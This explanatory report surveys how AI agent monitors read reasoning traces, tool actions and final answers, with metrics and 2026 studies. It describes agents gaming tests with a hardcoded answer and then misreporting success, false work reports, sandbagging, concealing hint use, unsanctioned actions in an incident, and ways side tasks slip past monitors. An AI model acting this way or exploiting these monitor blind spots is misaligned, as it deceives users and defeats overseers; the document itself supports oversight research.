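# Dividing AI monitoring between reasoning, final answers and actions

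## What can a monitor read, and why must it choose?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can take actions such as running commands, editing files, searching the web and sending messages. AI monitoring means checking what agents do, either while they work or afterwards, usually with a second AI model. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, a research group that tests advanced AI systems, reports that companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI monitors during training, evaluation and deployment. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as now the main form of oversight for the agents that AI companies run internally.

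Overseers need monitors because developers cannot yet guarantee how agents will behave. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was running a routine test of hacking ability when its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) recounts that AI agents in the test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately made the test permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off, but nobody had asked the agents to take such action.

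UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, "by examining its actions, outputs, and other available evidence". For a language-model agent, most of the readable evidence comes from three channels: the reasoning it writes for itself, the actions it takes through tools, and the final output it shows the user. Activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs, are also evidence, as OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) notes, but nobody can read them as text. Reading every channel closely with a strong monitor is expensive, so whoever runs an agent has to decide what to read, how closely and when.

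### One task, three records

In an invented example, a user asks a coding agent to repair a function that reads dates, because one of the project's forty tests fails. The agent first reasons that it should run the tests to see which one fails. It then makes a tool call, a request for outside software to run the test command, and gets back a result showing that thirty-nine tests pass and one fails on a date with the day before the month. The agent reasons that a proper repair would mean rewriting the function, but that it would be quicker to add a line that returns the expected answer for that one date. It adds the line, runs the tests again, sees all forty pass, and tells the user that the date function works and all tests pass.

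The reasoning trace (also called the chain of thought) contains the shortcut and the honest repair that the agent passed over. The actions, meaning the tool calls and their results, contain the odd line itself, though a reader needs to know some code to see what is wrong with it. The final output contains a true claim about the tests and a false claim about the function, so a monitor that reads only this output has very little evidence of the problem.

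Real reasoning traces may not be so explicit. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), researchers from many of the main AI companies and institutes, argue in their position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that traces are worth monitoring. They also stress that traces show only part of how a model reaches its answer, which makes a clean trace weaker evidence than an incriminating one.

In practice, the channels are interleaved. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, treats the sequence of thinking, tool call, tool result and closing text as a single turn, and more thinking can appear between tool calls. A long task may therefore contain hundreds of actions, with reasoning scattered among them and one final answer at the end.

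The channels are also less distinct than their names suggest, as code shows. If the user had asked for the date function in a chat window, the agent's line of code would have been part of its final output, and it would have done nothing until somebody ran it. The same line is an action when the agent writes it into a file through a tool, because any text that passes through a tool counts as an action.

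By that rule, a message to a third party is also an action, even though it consists of ordinary sentences for a human reader. *Rogue AI agents*, a commentary on the UK AISI incident, describes a model that created fake identities to influence the human maintainer of an open-source project. The harmful act was written persuasion, so a monitor that looks only for dangerous commands would miss it.

Progress notes are hard to classify because companies handle them differently. Many agents write short updates between tool calls, such as "found the bug, editing the file now." OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, tells developers to label these messages as commentary to keep them separate from the final answer. Anthropic's interface can return similar notes inside the blocks that otherwise carry reasoning. So a monitor that reads "outputs" may see these notes at one company but not at another.

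Researchers also differ in how they separate reasoning, final answers and actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) groups tool calls and outputs as "actions" and contrasts them with the chain of thought. An "action-only" monitor in one study may therefore have read the final answer as well, so anyone comparing detection rates across studies should first check what each monitor read.

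### How a monitor turns text into an alarm

A typical monitor is a language model with written instructions. It receives a description of what to look for, some part of the agent's record and usually the agent's task. It returns a score for how likely it is that something is wrong. In some runs in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), for example, the model under test had a side task to pursue alongside its main one. The monitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort, received the main task's prompt and the model's reasoning, and scored whether the reasoning contained evidence of the side task.

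Someone has to set a threshold above which a score raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more bad runs but also raises more false alarms. The experimenters in that study set the threshold using runs where the model had only the main task, so that 5 percent of these harmless runs would raise an alarm. They set it separately for each model, which was sensible because one model's ordinary reasoning may look more suspicious than another's. They then measured the monitor's errors on runs they had not used to set the threshold. On the runs they had used, the false alarm rate would have been 5 percent by construction.

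Korbak and colleagues list several ways to handle an alarm: blocking the response, replacing it with a safer action, or reviewing it in more depth. An operator can also pause the agent until someone has reviewed the case. Often, further automated checks come before any human review. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system in which a model reviews the traffic, followed by an AI investigator and a further automated investigation, before a case reaches the people who respond.

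How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on what happens after each alarm. If the system discards the agent's step and has it try again, a false alarm wastes only a little computing, and Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with a high rate of false alarms can be useful in such a setting. The same monitor is close to worthless if each alarm means calling an engineer at night.

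### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 runs, of which 100 are bad. The counts below are invented.

| | Monitor flags | Monitor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 out of 575, or about 14 percent. About six out of seven flags are false, despite the respectable true and false positive rates, because harmless runs are so much more common than bad ones.

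Precision falls as bad runs get rarer, even if the monitor stays the same. If one run in 10,000 were bad, instead of one in 100, this monitor would still flag about 500 harmless runs, and roughly one alarm in 600 would be real. Accuracy doesn't help either, because a monitor that never flagged anything would classify about 99 percent of the runs in the table correctly.

Researchers who want a single number often use g-mean², the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate, which is the share of harmless runs that the monitor correctly passes. In the table, it is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. The g-mean is the geometric mean of the two rates, so squaring it gives their product. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags at random with probability *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 0.25. The measure is convenient for comparing experiments because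 it does not depend on how common bad runs are, but for the same reason an operator can infer almost nothing from a good score about how many false alarms to expect.

Some experiments need a variant because the experimenters cannot identify which individual runs are bad. They plant a cue in a question, such as a hint towards a particular answer, and test whether the monitor can tell that the model relied on it. But the model might have given the same answer without the cue. If 70 percent of answers match the hint when it is present and 30 percent match when it is absent, the hint accounts for about 40 of every 70 matching answers, but nobody knows which 40. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore sets a minimum share of the matching answers that a useful monitor should flag and calculates the true positive rate from that. It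 also calculates the true negative rate separately for questions with and without the cue and combines the two, so that a monitor cannot score well merely by not flagging answers to questions without one.

It is not always clear what these numbers measure. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes monitorability as an intrinsic property of the model under observation, independent of the monitor's abilities, but quantifies it with a g-mean² that depends on the monitor used. METR distinguishes monitoring performance, which belongs to a particular setup, from monitorability, which is whatever makes a system easier or harder to monitor. METR's usage seems safer because any published detection rate describes an agent, a monitor, a channel and a threshold together, and changing one of them can change the result.

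### Before the action or after it

A synchronous monitor has to approve an action before the agent can carry it out, while an asynchronous monitor reviews the record afterwards. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls asynchronous monitoring "offline monitoring". In the setup it describes, AI monitors read transcripts of agents' work and flag suspicious activity, then human reviewers judge whether it is concerning and choose a response.

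Only a synchronous monitor can prevent the first harmful action, but it has less to read. In the date example, a synchronous monitor that checks the file edit can read the edit and the reasoning before it, but the second test run and the agent's claim to the user do not exist yet. An asynchronous monitor can compare all of these and take longer to do so. However, it cannot recall an email or make a leaked password secret again, so it suits harms that build up slowly or that someone can reverse.

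An operator with "real-time" monitoring may or may not check each action before it happens. A monitor that watches a run live may stop it at the third bad step without having had to approve the first two. UK AISI committed to real-time monitoring of its evaluations after its July incident, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it has made the change. Faster monitoring does narrow the gap between reviewing actions afterwards and approving them beforehand. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviewed their work after the fact when SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reported that a shorter delay could eventually allow checks before actions.

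### Four limits

The first obstacle to having the strongest available model read everything before every action is the amount of text. Language models process text in tokens, pieces of roughly a word or less, and providers charge by the token. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, a model may produce anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a problem. In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so a monitor that skipped the reasoning would have about a seventh as much to read. Synchronous checks multiply the load if the monitor rereads the history each time. For a run of 100 steps with 1,000 tokens each, a monitor that reads once at the end processes 100,000 tokens, while one that rereads the full history before every step processes about five million.

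Monitoring also adds delay, which spending more money does not always remove. A two-second check barely matters for one action, but over 200 tool calls it leaves the agent idle for nearly seven minutes. A stronger monitor that reasons at length before giving a score makes the wait longer.

Human reviewers' time is also limited. At ten minutes each, the 575 flags in the table would take 96 hours to review, most of them spent on harmless runs. Companies work at a far larger scale. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's system had covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months, with about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. A false positive rate of 5 percent, common enough in experiments, would have produced at least half a million. A threshold that works in a paper can therefore flag too many runs for people to review, though it may work well as an early filter. Splitting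 a fixed budget between filters and reviewers requires a separate calculation.

The fourth limit is access. Many operators cannot monitor a model's raw reasoning because the provider withholds it. No setting in Anthropic's interface returns Claude's raw reasoning. Customers get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on the newer models, and Anthropic charges them for the full reasoning in either case. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of the models it hosts and offers summaries on request. The exception is gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of models with downloadable weights. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how those who host these models can pass on the raw reasoning.

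Anthropic says it does this to prevent misuse. Korbak and colleagues raise a different worry, that if users could see the traces, developers would come under pressure to train them to look safe, which could destroy their value as evidence. The paper doesn't recommend for or against showing them. Even full access may become less useful, since UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make agents monitorable are weakening.

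A developer and its customer can therefore face different monitoring choices for the same agent. The developer can weigh raw reasoning against actions. A bank that rents the agent can read the final answers and the tool calls that its own software carries out, but at best a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas, which is probably enough for following the agent's work. But the agent may reveal a shortcut in a passing remark, and a detection rate measured on raw traces doesn't show how often such remarks survive summarising.

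## What does each channel reveal that the others hide?

Actions show what an agent changed, reasoning can show what it was trying to do, and final answers show what it told the user. A customer who can read only the tool calls and answers will therefore catch some kinds of misconduct as easily as the developer, but will rarely catch others.

### Effects, aims and claims

Some misconduct is bad because of its effects, whatever the agent intended. If an agent deletes a customer's records or copies files to an outside server, the command and its result show the damage. UK AISI's security team noticed the July incident through unusual data transfers. An agent may need only one command to cause such harm, and the reasoning before it may be a single bland sentence.

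Reasoning matters most when the same behaviour could be innocent or not. One example is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model lacked the knowledge or hid it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that the worrying part is why the model gave the false answers, which are not dangerous in themselves.

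Reasoning can also reveal an aim before the agent acts on it. Korbak and colleagues give examples of models writing "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning traces, or explaining that they are transferring money because a website instructed them to. In a log of tool calls, that transfer might look like any other payment. A plan that the agent drops or has not yet acted on does not appear in the log.

The typical misconduct in final answers is a false report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 work reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24 percent). In one case from the same collection of sessions, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong place, so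 the pull request the user cared about had not changed. A monitor would have had to compare the answer with the actions to catch this, because the answer alone did not reveal the error and each action was genuine work that would not have looked suspicious.

Many such reports are probably mistakes rather than lies, but they still mislead the user. Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them, and 69.3 percent of these overstated what the work had achieved. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies users' accounts of failed delegation and attributes 679 of them, or 10.3 percent, to agents misdescribing their own actions. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58 percent of misalignment episodes. These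 percentages have different denominators, so they are not comparable, but each suggests that false reporting is routine.

### How much can a trace add?

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out what a monitor can gain from reading an AI's reasoning. Their model has four parts: a prompt, the AI's reasoning, an output (a final answer or an action), and a property of the output that someone wants to detect. The prompt influences the reasoning, both influence the output, and the prompt and output together determine how likely the property is. In the date function example, the prompt is the request for a repair, the output is the edited code, and the property is whether the code merely returns the expected answer for one date.

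They compare three kinds of monitor:

- A prompt-only monitor reads just the task. This can be informative, since some tasks tempt agents to cheat more than others.
- A reasoning monitor reads the task and the trace, and has to predict the property without seeing the output.
- An output monitor reads the task and the output, without the trace.

To find out what the trace could add at best, Anwar and colleagues first imagine monitors that make perfect use of whatever they read. The uplift is the accuracy of the ideal reasoning monitor minus the accuracy of the ideal prompt-only monitor. It can never be negative, because an ideal monitor can ignore a useless trace. It also has a ceiling:

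uplift ≤ √(2 × *I*)

Here *I* is the conditional mutual information between the trace and the property, or how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the property once the prompt is known. Reading the trace can raise accuracy by at most the square root of twice *I*. If the trace contains no information about the property beyond what is in the prompt, no monitor, however capable, can gain accuracy by reading it.

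The ceiling is only informative when *I* is small. A trace with 0.007 bits of information about the property can raise accuracy by at most about ten percentage points. For a trace with a full bit the ceiling is above 100 points, which rules out nothing. (The formula uses natural logarithms, so a figure in bits has to be multiplied by about 0.69 first.)

Another calculation in the paper shows how much information a monitor needs from the trace to reach a given accuracy. If the prompt alone leaves the property equally likely to be present or absent, the monitor needs at least 0.119 bits to be right 70 percent of the time, 0.531 bits for 90 percent, and 0.919 bits for 99 percent. A trace with occasional hints might therefore be enough for a rough filter, but a nearly certain verdict requires a trace that reveals the property almost completely.

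These figures measure accuracy, though, which is not very informative when misconduct is rare. If one run in 100 is bad, a monitor that passes everything is already 99 percent accurate, so reading the reasoning can add at most one percentage point, even if it raises recall from zero to 100 percent. The theory is therefore better at showing when reading the reasoning cannot help than at showing how much an operator would gain from it.

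### Why a link to the output is not enough

Anwar and colleagues prove that a trace can clearly shape the output without being worth monitoring. The information that a trace holds about the output is the sum of its information about the property and its information about the rest of the output once the property is known. The total can be large while the part about the property is zero, and then the uplift is zero too.

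For instance, the coding agent's trace might show which library it will use, what it will call the variables and where the new code will go, but not whether the code will handle every date or only one. A reader could then predict most of the file and still have to guess whether the agent will cheat. A trace with no information about the output cannot help predict any property of it, so a link between reasoning and output is necessary for useful monitoring, but this example shows that it is not sufficient.

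A link between a model's reasoning and its output doesn't prove that the reasoning influenced the output. There would also be a link if the model chose its output first and then wrote a justification for it, or if it copied part of its output into the reasoning.

Within this framework, an ideal output monitor always does at least as well as an ideal reasoning monitor, because it has access to the output that the other can only predict. The gap can be wide when the same trace could lead to many different outputs and the property depends on which one the model produces. In an example from Anwar and colleagues, a trace perfectly describes a correct recursive algorithm, but the program may still crash because of a detail that the model settles only while writing the code, such as copying a large matrix at each recursive call. A coarse property, such as whether the output will contain code, is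 much easier to predict from the reasoning.

Reading the reasoning can work better in practice than reading the output because real monitors are not ideal. The output may contain all the evidence, but in a form that takes a lot of work to extract. A weak monitor may miss the problem in one line of date-handling code but catch it in a sentence about returning the expected answer for that date. Anwar and colleagues use the term "usable information" for what a monitor of limited ability can extract. The reasoning may hold more usable information than the output even though it holds less information in total.

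The framework leaves out the cases where reasoning provides the most distinctive evidence. Because it requires the monitored property to depend on the output, it cannot distinguish a wrong answer given in ignorance from the same answer given to deceive. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not apply to properties of the AI itself or its computation, such as its awareness of its situation.

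### Two ways for a monitor to go wrong

A reasoning monitor in effect has to predict what the agent will do, given the prompt and the trace, and judge whether that would be misconduct. Anwar and colleagues define an error for each task. The information gap is how far the monitor's predictions are from the agent's real behaviour, and the elicitation error is how far its judgement of an output is from the correct one.

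Suppose the agent's trace includes the phrase "handle the odd date directly". A monitor that predicts a general repair has misread the plan, and this error is part of the information gap. A monitor that predicts the exact line of code but labels it an acceptable repair has made an elicitation error, perhaps because its instructions didn't define cheating.

The paper measures both distances with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, which is zero when they agree. The result is another ceiling:

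lost accuracy ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

A real monitor is less accurate than the ideal reasoning monitor by at most the square root of twice the sum of the two errors. An operator can rely on this guarantee only if both errors are small.

To narrow the information gap, an operator can choose a monitor that predicts the agent better, or train one on examples of the agent's prompts, traces and outputs. A second copy of the agent would remove the gap, because its predictions match the agent's behaviour by construction. To reduce elicitation error, the operator needs a more capable monitor, more computing time for each judgement, or clearer instructions. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for current models, because these models have little ability to hide meaning in innocent-looking text. Many known failures are elicitation errors, including cases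 where monitors accepted misleading rationalisations in the trace.

Using a copy of the agent has a weakness. If the copy also classes the special-case line as a fair repair, it will predict the line perfectly and approve it. All of the remaining loss is then elicitation error, which using a copy does not reduce.

### Why hard tasks force reasoning into the open

Whether a trace contains the relevant information depends partly on whether the model needed to write that information down. Korbak and colleagues base their argument on the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. While a transformer produces one token, information moves through its layers only from earlier ones to later ones, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can do when each step depends on the last. To use a conclusion reached in the last layers for further reasoning in the earlier ones, the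 model has to write it down and read it back in. The trace therefore serves as working memory, like the paper on which a person does long division.

So a long enough chain of dependent steps must pass through the written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues add that people can normally understand this writing, because models learn from human text to use words in roughly their ordinary senses. They also think many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's systems, probably require planning and care to avoid detection. If so, a model would have to write down some of its reasoning to cause them.

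A model thinks out loud from necessity when it can't do a task silently, and from propensity when it could but tends to think out loud anyway. A monitor can use both, but propensity is less dependable because a change in training may weaken it.

Researchers can test whether a model relies on its reasoning trace by altering the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), the experimenters replaced reasoning with ellipses or misleading steps to look for answers the model had settled on before it wrote anything. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) finds that the written steps had little influence on the answer in easy tasks, while in hard ones the model tended to follow a mistake in the trace through to the end.

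This supports the argument from necessity, but how hard a task is depends on the model. Llama models followed errors more than Gemma models did on the same tasks. A stronger model may therefore not write out steps that a weaker one has to, so an operator who upgrades an agent cannot assume its traces will remain as informative.

### What the argument does not cover

An agent needs no working memory to tell a simple lie. It can write "all tests pass" without having run them, and it can forward a password with a single tool call. Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions will need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI with high-stakes tasks. The working-memory argument therefore gives some reason to expect that monitoring reasoning will catch elaborate schemes, but almost no reason to expect it to catch careless or impulsive acts.

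Even when a model needs its reasoning trace to solve a hard task, a consideration it leaves out of the trace may sway its answer, including one that would incriminate it. Bürger and colleagues tested for this by giving Qwen3-8B, a small model, medical records with 22 attributes per patient and asking it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They counted the reasoning as necessary only where the model had less than a 1 percent chance of reaching the correct diagnosis without it. Then they removed one attribute from a case and sampled many new responses. If correct diagnoses became rarer, the attribute must have contributed to some of them.

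By this estimate, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct responses, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 percent. The reasoning traces almost never gave either as a reason. The model that judged the traces counted an attribute only if the reasoning used it, not if the trace merely repeated it.

The researchers tested whether attributes such as the patient's sex influenced the answer in a single unwritten step at the end of the reasoning. They took traces written without the attribute, found the point where the model had settled on its answer, and inserted the attribute there. This produced only about 7 percent of the full effect for sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine field. The attributes therefore seem to have mostly influenced the reasoning as the model wrote it, even though the model didn't give them as reasons.

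Bürger and colleagues conclude that "necessary" is too coarse a category, because a model may need its trace for the task without needing it for the particular thing the monitor is looking for. They suspect that traces become reliable when the model has to spend a long, unbroken run of steps on that thing, but they have not tested this. Their experiments covered only harmless questions and models of up to 31 billion parameters. Their metric could not detect overstatement, so a model that called every attribute influential would have received a perfect score.

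Many tests of monitors instruct a model to do something and hide it. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) reports that when a casual aside in the prompt nudged the model instead, detection from its reasoning fell by 41 to 46 percentage points in two of four settings. Tests with explicit instructions may be easier for monitors because the model can discuss its order to conceal something, and a model that has merely picked up a bias has no such order.

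### Legibility and coverage

Necessity guarantees little about a particular trace, so developers need ways to examine traces directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes two tests developed at Google DeepMind. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning the person would need to reach the same answer. A language model with written instructions scores each from 0 to 4.

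Their instructions include a worked example in which the model has to find the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. All the traces below lead to the correct answer, 5.

| Reasoning in the trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras's theorem and shows all the arithmetic | 4 | 4 |
| Shows all the arithmetic but omits the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Jumps straight to the square root of 25 | 4 | 2 |
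| Gives a complete explanation in German to an English question | 0 | 4 |
| Describes clouds shaped like the numbers | 2 | 2 |
| Consists of gibberish | 0 | 0 |

Emmons and colleagues are deliberately strict in giving German a zero, because they assume that the person reading the trace wrote the prompt, and they want an unexpected change of language to stand out. They score only difficult tasks, where the model probably needed its reasoning, and only correct answers, so that they don't mistake a confused model for an opaque one.

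In Anwar and colleagues' terms, illegible reasoning widens the information gap for a monitor that reads no better than a person, but a better monitor might close it. Poor coverage is harder to fix because no monitor can read a step that the model left out. The two scores can also differ, and some models in Anwar and colleagues' training experiments ended with almost perfect legibility but coverage below 1.

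Emmons and colleagues tested five models on hard questions in mathematics, science and abstract reasoning. Average legibility ranged from 97.33 to 99.94 percent of the maximum score, and average coverage ranged from 95.27 percent for Qwen3 235B to 99.38 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were good results for 2025 models, but some traces omitted most of the calculations, and others appeared to contain an unacknowledged guess at a crucial step.

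Full marks for coverage mean that the trace contains enough reasoning to reach the answer, but that reasoning may not be what produced it. In another triangle example, the trace derives 5 correctly and then rejects it in favour of an invented "Newton's law of triangles", yet it still scores 4 on both tests if the final answer is 5. The trace for a thyroid diagnosis could likewise earn full marks without mentioning that the patient's sex had swayed the diagnosis, if the rest of the evidence supported it. Emmons and colleagues also warn that the tests measure how open a model is by default, and cannot replace tests on a model that is trying to evade its monitor.

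### What models leave out of their answers

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared models' reasoning with their final answers to the user. The 12 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so Young could read their raw reasoning traces. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints attached. The six types of hint included a professor's opinion, information about how a grader would mark the answer, and an answer key obtained without authorisation.

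Young started with roughly 35,000 responses and kept the 10,506 in which the model chose the wrong option that the hint recommended. A program then searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
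| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

A monitor searching only the answers would have found the keywords in about 33 percent of cases, compared with about 88 percent for one searching only the reasoning. Searching the answers as well as the reasoning would have caught only 48 more cases. In 11.8 percent of cases, the keywords appeared in neither text.

Models varied widely around these averages. The share of cases with keywords only in the reasoning ran from 19.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash. For GPT-OSS-120B, 93 percent of the reasoning traces contained a keyword, but none of the 819 answers did. The results also varied by type of hint. Models were fairly open about deferring to a professor, mentioning it in both the reasoning and the answer in 58.8 percent of those cases. When the hint was an unauthorised answer key, they mentioned it only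 in the reasoning in 62.7 percent of cases.

Leaving something out of an answer is not always concealment. Among the models with the largest gaps, the most common pattern was a long trace followed by a bare letter such as "C", which leaves out all the reasoning, innocent or not. Other cases look more like concealment. On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's trace contained a medical reason for one option. In its answer, the model then defended the option in the hint with a physiological explanation that appeared nowhere in the trace. A user who saw only the answer would have read a confident medical argument with no sign of the hint.

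Keyword matching is a weak way to measure any of this. It would miss a paraphrase such as "the person asking seems knowledgeable" and count words like "source" and "pattern" even when they had nothing to do with the hint. A trace of several thousand tokens has far more chances to match than a one-letter answer, and a trace that merely repeats the question will match even if the hint had no influence. Young's method cannot exclude such repetition, as Bürger and colleagues did. The selected cases may also include some in which the model would have picked the same wrong option without any hint. Length limits cut off about 6.5 percent of the responses, though Young estimates that this shifted the overall rates by three percentage points at most.

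The direction of the difference is easier to trust than its size, because answer-only cases were so rare. Young suggests flagging any divergence between reasoning and answer, but that would probably produce many false alarms, since every short answer leaves out most of the reasoning behind it. Final answers can still be useful to a monitor that can read the reasoning, despite the 0.5 percent figure, because Young was counting admissions, which models seldom make to the user without also making them in the trace. Yang and colleagues counted false claims made to the user, which a monitor that skips the final answer may never see.

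## How much more is caught by reading reasoning, actions or both?

Young's keyword counts show where evidence appears, but a monitor also has to recognise it without raising too many false alarms. In 2026, several groups ran the most direct test, giving monitors different channels and comparing how many bad runs they caught. Adding reasoning to actions or answers nearly always helped, but the gain ranged from a few percentage points to more than 70, and in one sabotage test the actions were the better channel.

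### Agents with a side task

METR published its first results in January 2026. In its tests, an agent has an ordinary main task and a side task, which it should complete without alerting a monitor. The side task stands in for sabotage or sandbagging.

The six main tasks would take a person from two minutes to several hours. One was to find out how many votes were cast in an Austrian election, and another was a machine-learning exercise. The nine side tasks ranged from counting the odd numbers in a short list to solving a two-hour puzzle. Some would be alarming in real work, such as installing a software package with a known security flaw. METR knew which runs were bad because it had assigned the side tasks and checked whether the agent completed them.

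The monitor read the main task and the transcript, but not the instructions for the side task. It estimated the probability that the agent was pursuing something other than its assigned work. METR used runs that had only a main task to fix the false alarm rate at 5 percent for each agent-monitor pair.

METR's main measure is the share of runs that went uncaught, where the agent completed the side task and the monitor did not flag the run. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model can finish in about half of its attempts. With the reasoning hidden, more runs went uncaught when the agent's time horizon was longer relative to the monitor's.

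To measure how much reading the reasoning helped, METR averaged its monitors' catch rates over only the runs where the agent had completed the side task. For GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, the monitors caught 52 percent of these runs without the reasoning and 80 percent with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they caught 72 percent without it and 78 percent with it. With false alarms fixed at 5 percent, the g-mean² rises from about 0.49 to 0.76 for GPT-5, but only from 0.68 to 0.74 for Claude.

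METR corrected these figures in July 2026. The earlier GPT-5 figures were 30 and 88 percent, which made the gain from reading the reasoning look about twice as large. METR's summary still gives the old gain of over 50 points.

Claude's smaller gain has at least two possible explanations. METR had GPT-5's raw reasoning traces but only summaries of Claude's. The monitors also caught Claude so often from its actions that there was less room for improvement. METR cannot tell which had the larger effect, which matters to the many customers who can only get summaries. The comparison within each model is also imperfect, because METR could use only its public main tasks for runs with visible reasoning, so part of the gain may come from a different mix of tasks.

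As a monitor, GPT-5 caught nearly every run with a long or conspicuous side task. It mostly failed when the agent could do the side task in its reasoning and then write a number or a few words into a notes file. The actions in those runs showed almost no sign of the side task, so METR doubts that even a very capable monitor would find it there.

Other monitors detected the odd behaviour but treated it as legitimate. When an agent ran a program that looks for security weaknesses, GPT-4o concluded that this might help with the main task of coaxing a secret out of another model in conversation. Anwar and colleagues would call this an elicitation error, and giving the monitor more to read does not necessarily fix it. More text could even worsen the results of the weakest monitors. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not process 23 percent of its transcripts, mostly ones that included reasoning, because they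 were too long, and METR gave each of these a suspicion score of zero.

### Questions with a planted cue

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested monitoring of reasoning, answers and both together on much smaller models. A looped model sends each token through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it has to write anything. The study examined whether this makes the model's written reasoning less useful to a monitor.

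The models answered questions that contained a planted cue. In five tasks, the cue was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it was a condition the model was supposed to take into account, such as a user preference. The monitor, Qwen3.8-27B, judged whether the text showed that the model had relied on the cue. The test measures how openly a model reports an influence, since relying on these cues isn't misconduct.

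As with the hints described earlier, Wang and colleagues can only estimate the minimum share of answers that must have depended on the cue. Their score is the share of successful answers that the monitor flags, divided by that minimum and capped at 100 percent. If the minimum is 57 percent, a monitor that flagged half the successful answers would score 88 percent. A monitor that flagged every answer would score 100 percent, because the score has no penalty for false alarms.

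The tasks involve no tools, so the "action" is just the final answer. (One passage in the paper describes the action-only monitor as reading the reasoning too, but the later analysis makes sense only if it read the answer alone.) These are the scores for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, with its default of four loops and no instruction to hide the cue:

| Task | Answer only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
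| Law (condition) | 95.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Knowledge (condition) | 80.0% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| Preference (condition) | 83.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Health (user's guess) | 4.2% | 55.5% | 57.1% |
| Safety (user's guess) | 4.1% | 28.5% | 31.7% |
| Engineering (user's guess) | 14.3% | 55.8% | 61.0% |
| Logic (user's guess) | 1.1% | 73.2% | 83.4% |
| Science (user's guess) | 5.0% | 66.2% | 64.8% |
| Average | 35.9% | 72.2% | 74.7% |

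The answer-only average of 36 percent is misleading because it combines averages of 86 percent for conditions and 6 percent for guesses. A model asked to weigh some evidence naturally cites it when explaining its answer. But when a model has adopted the user's guess, it rarely discloses this in the answer, though it often does in its reasoning. Young found a similar contrast between professors' opinions and stolen answer keys.

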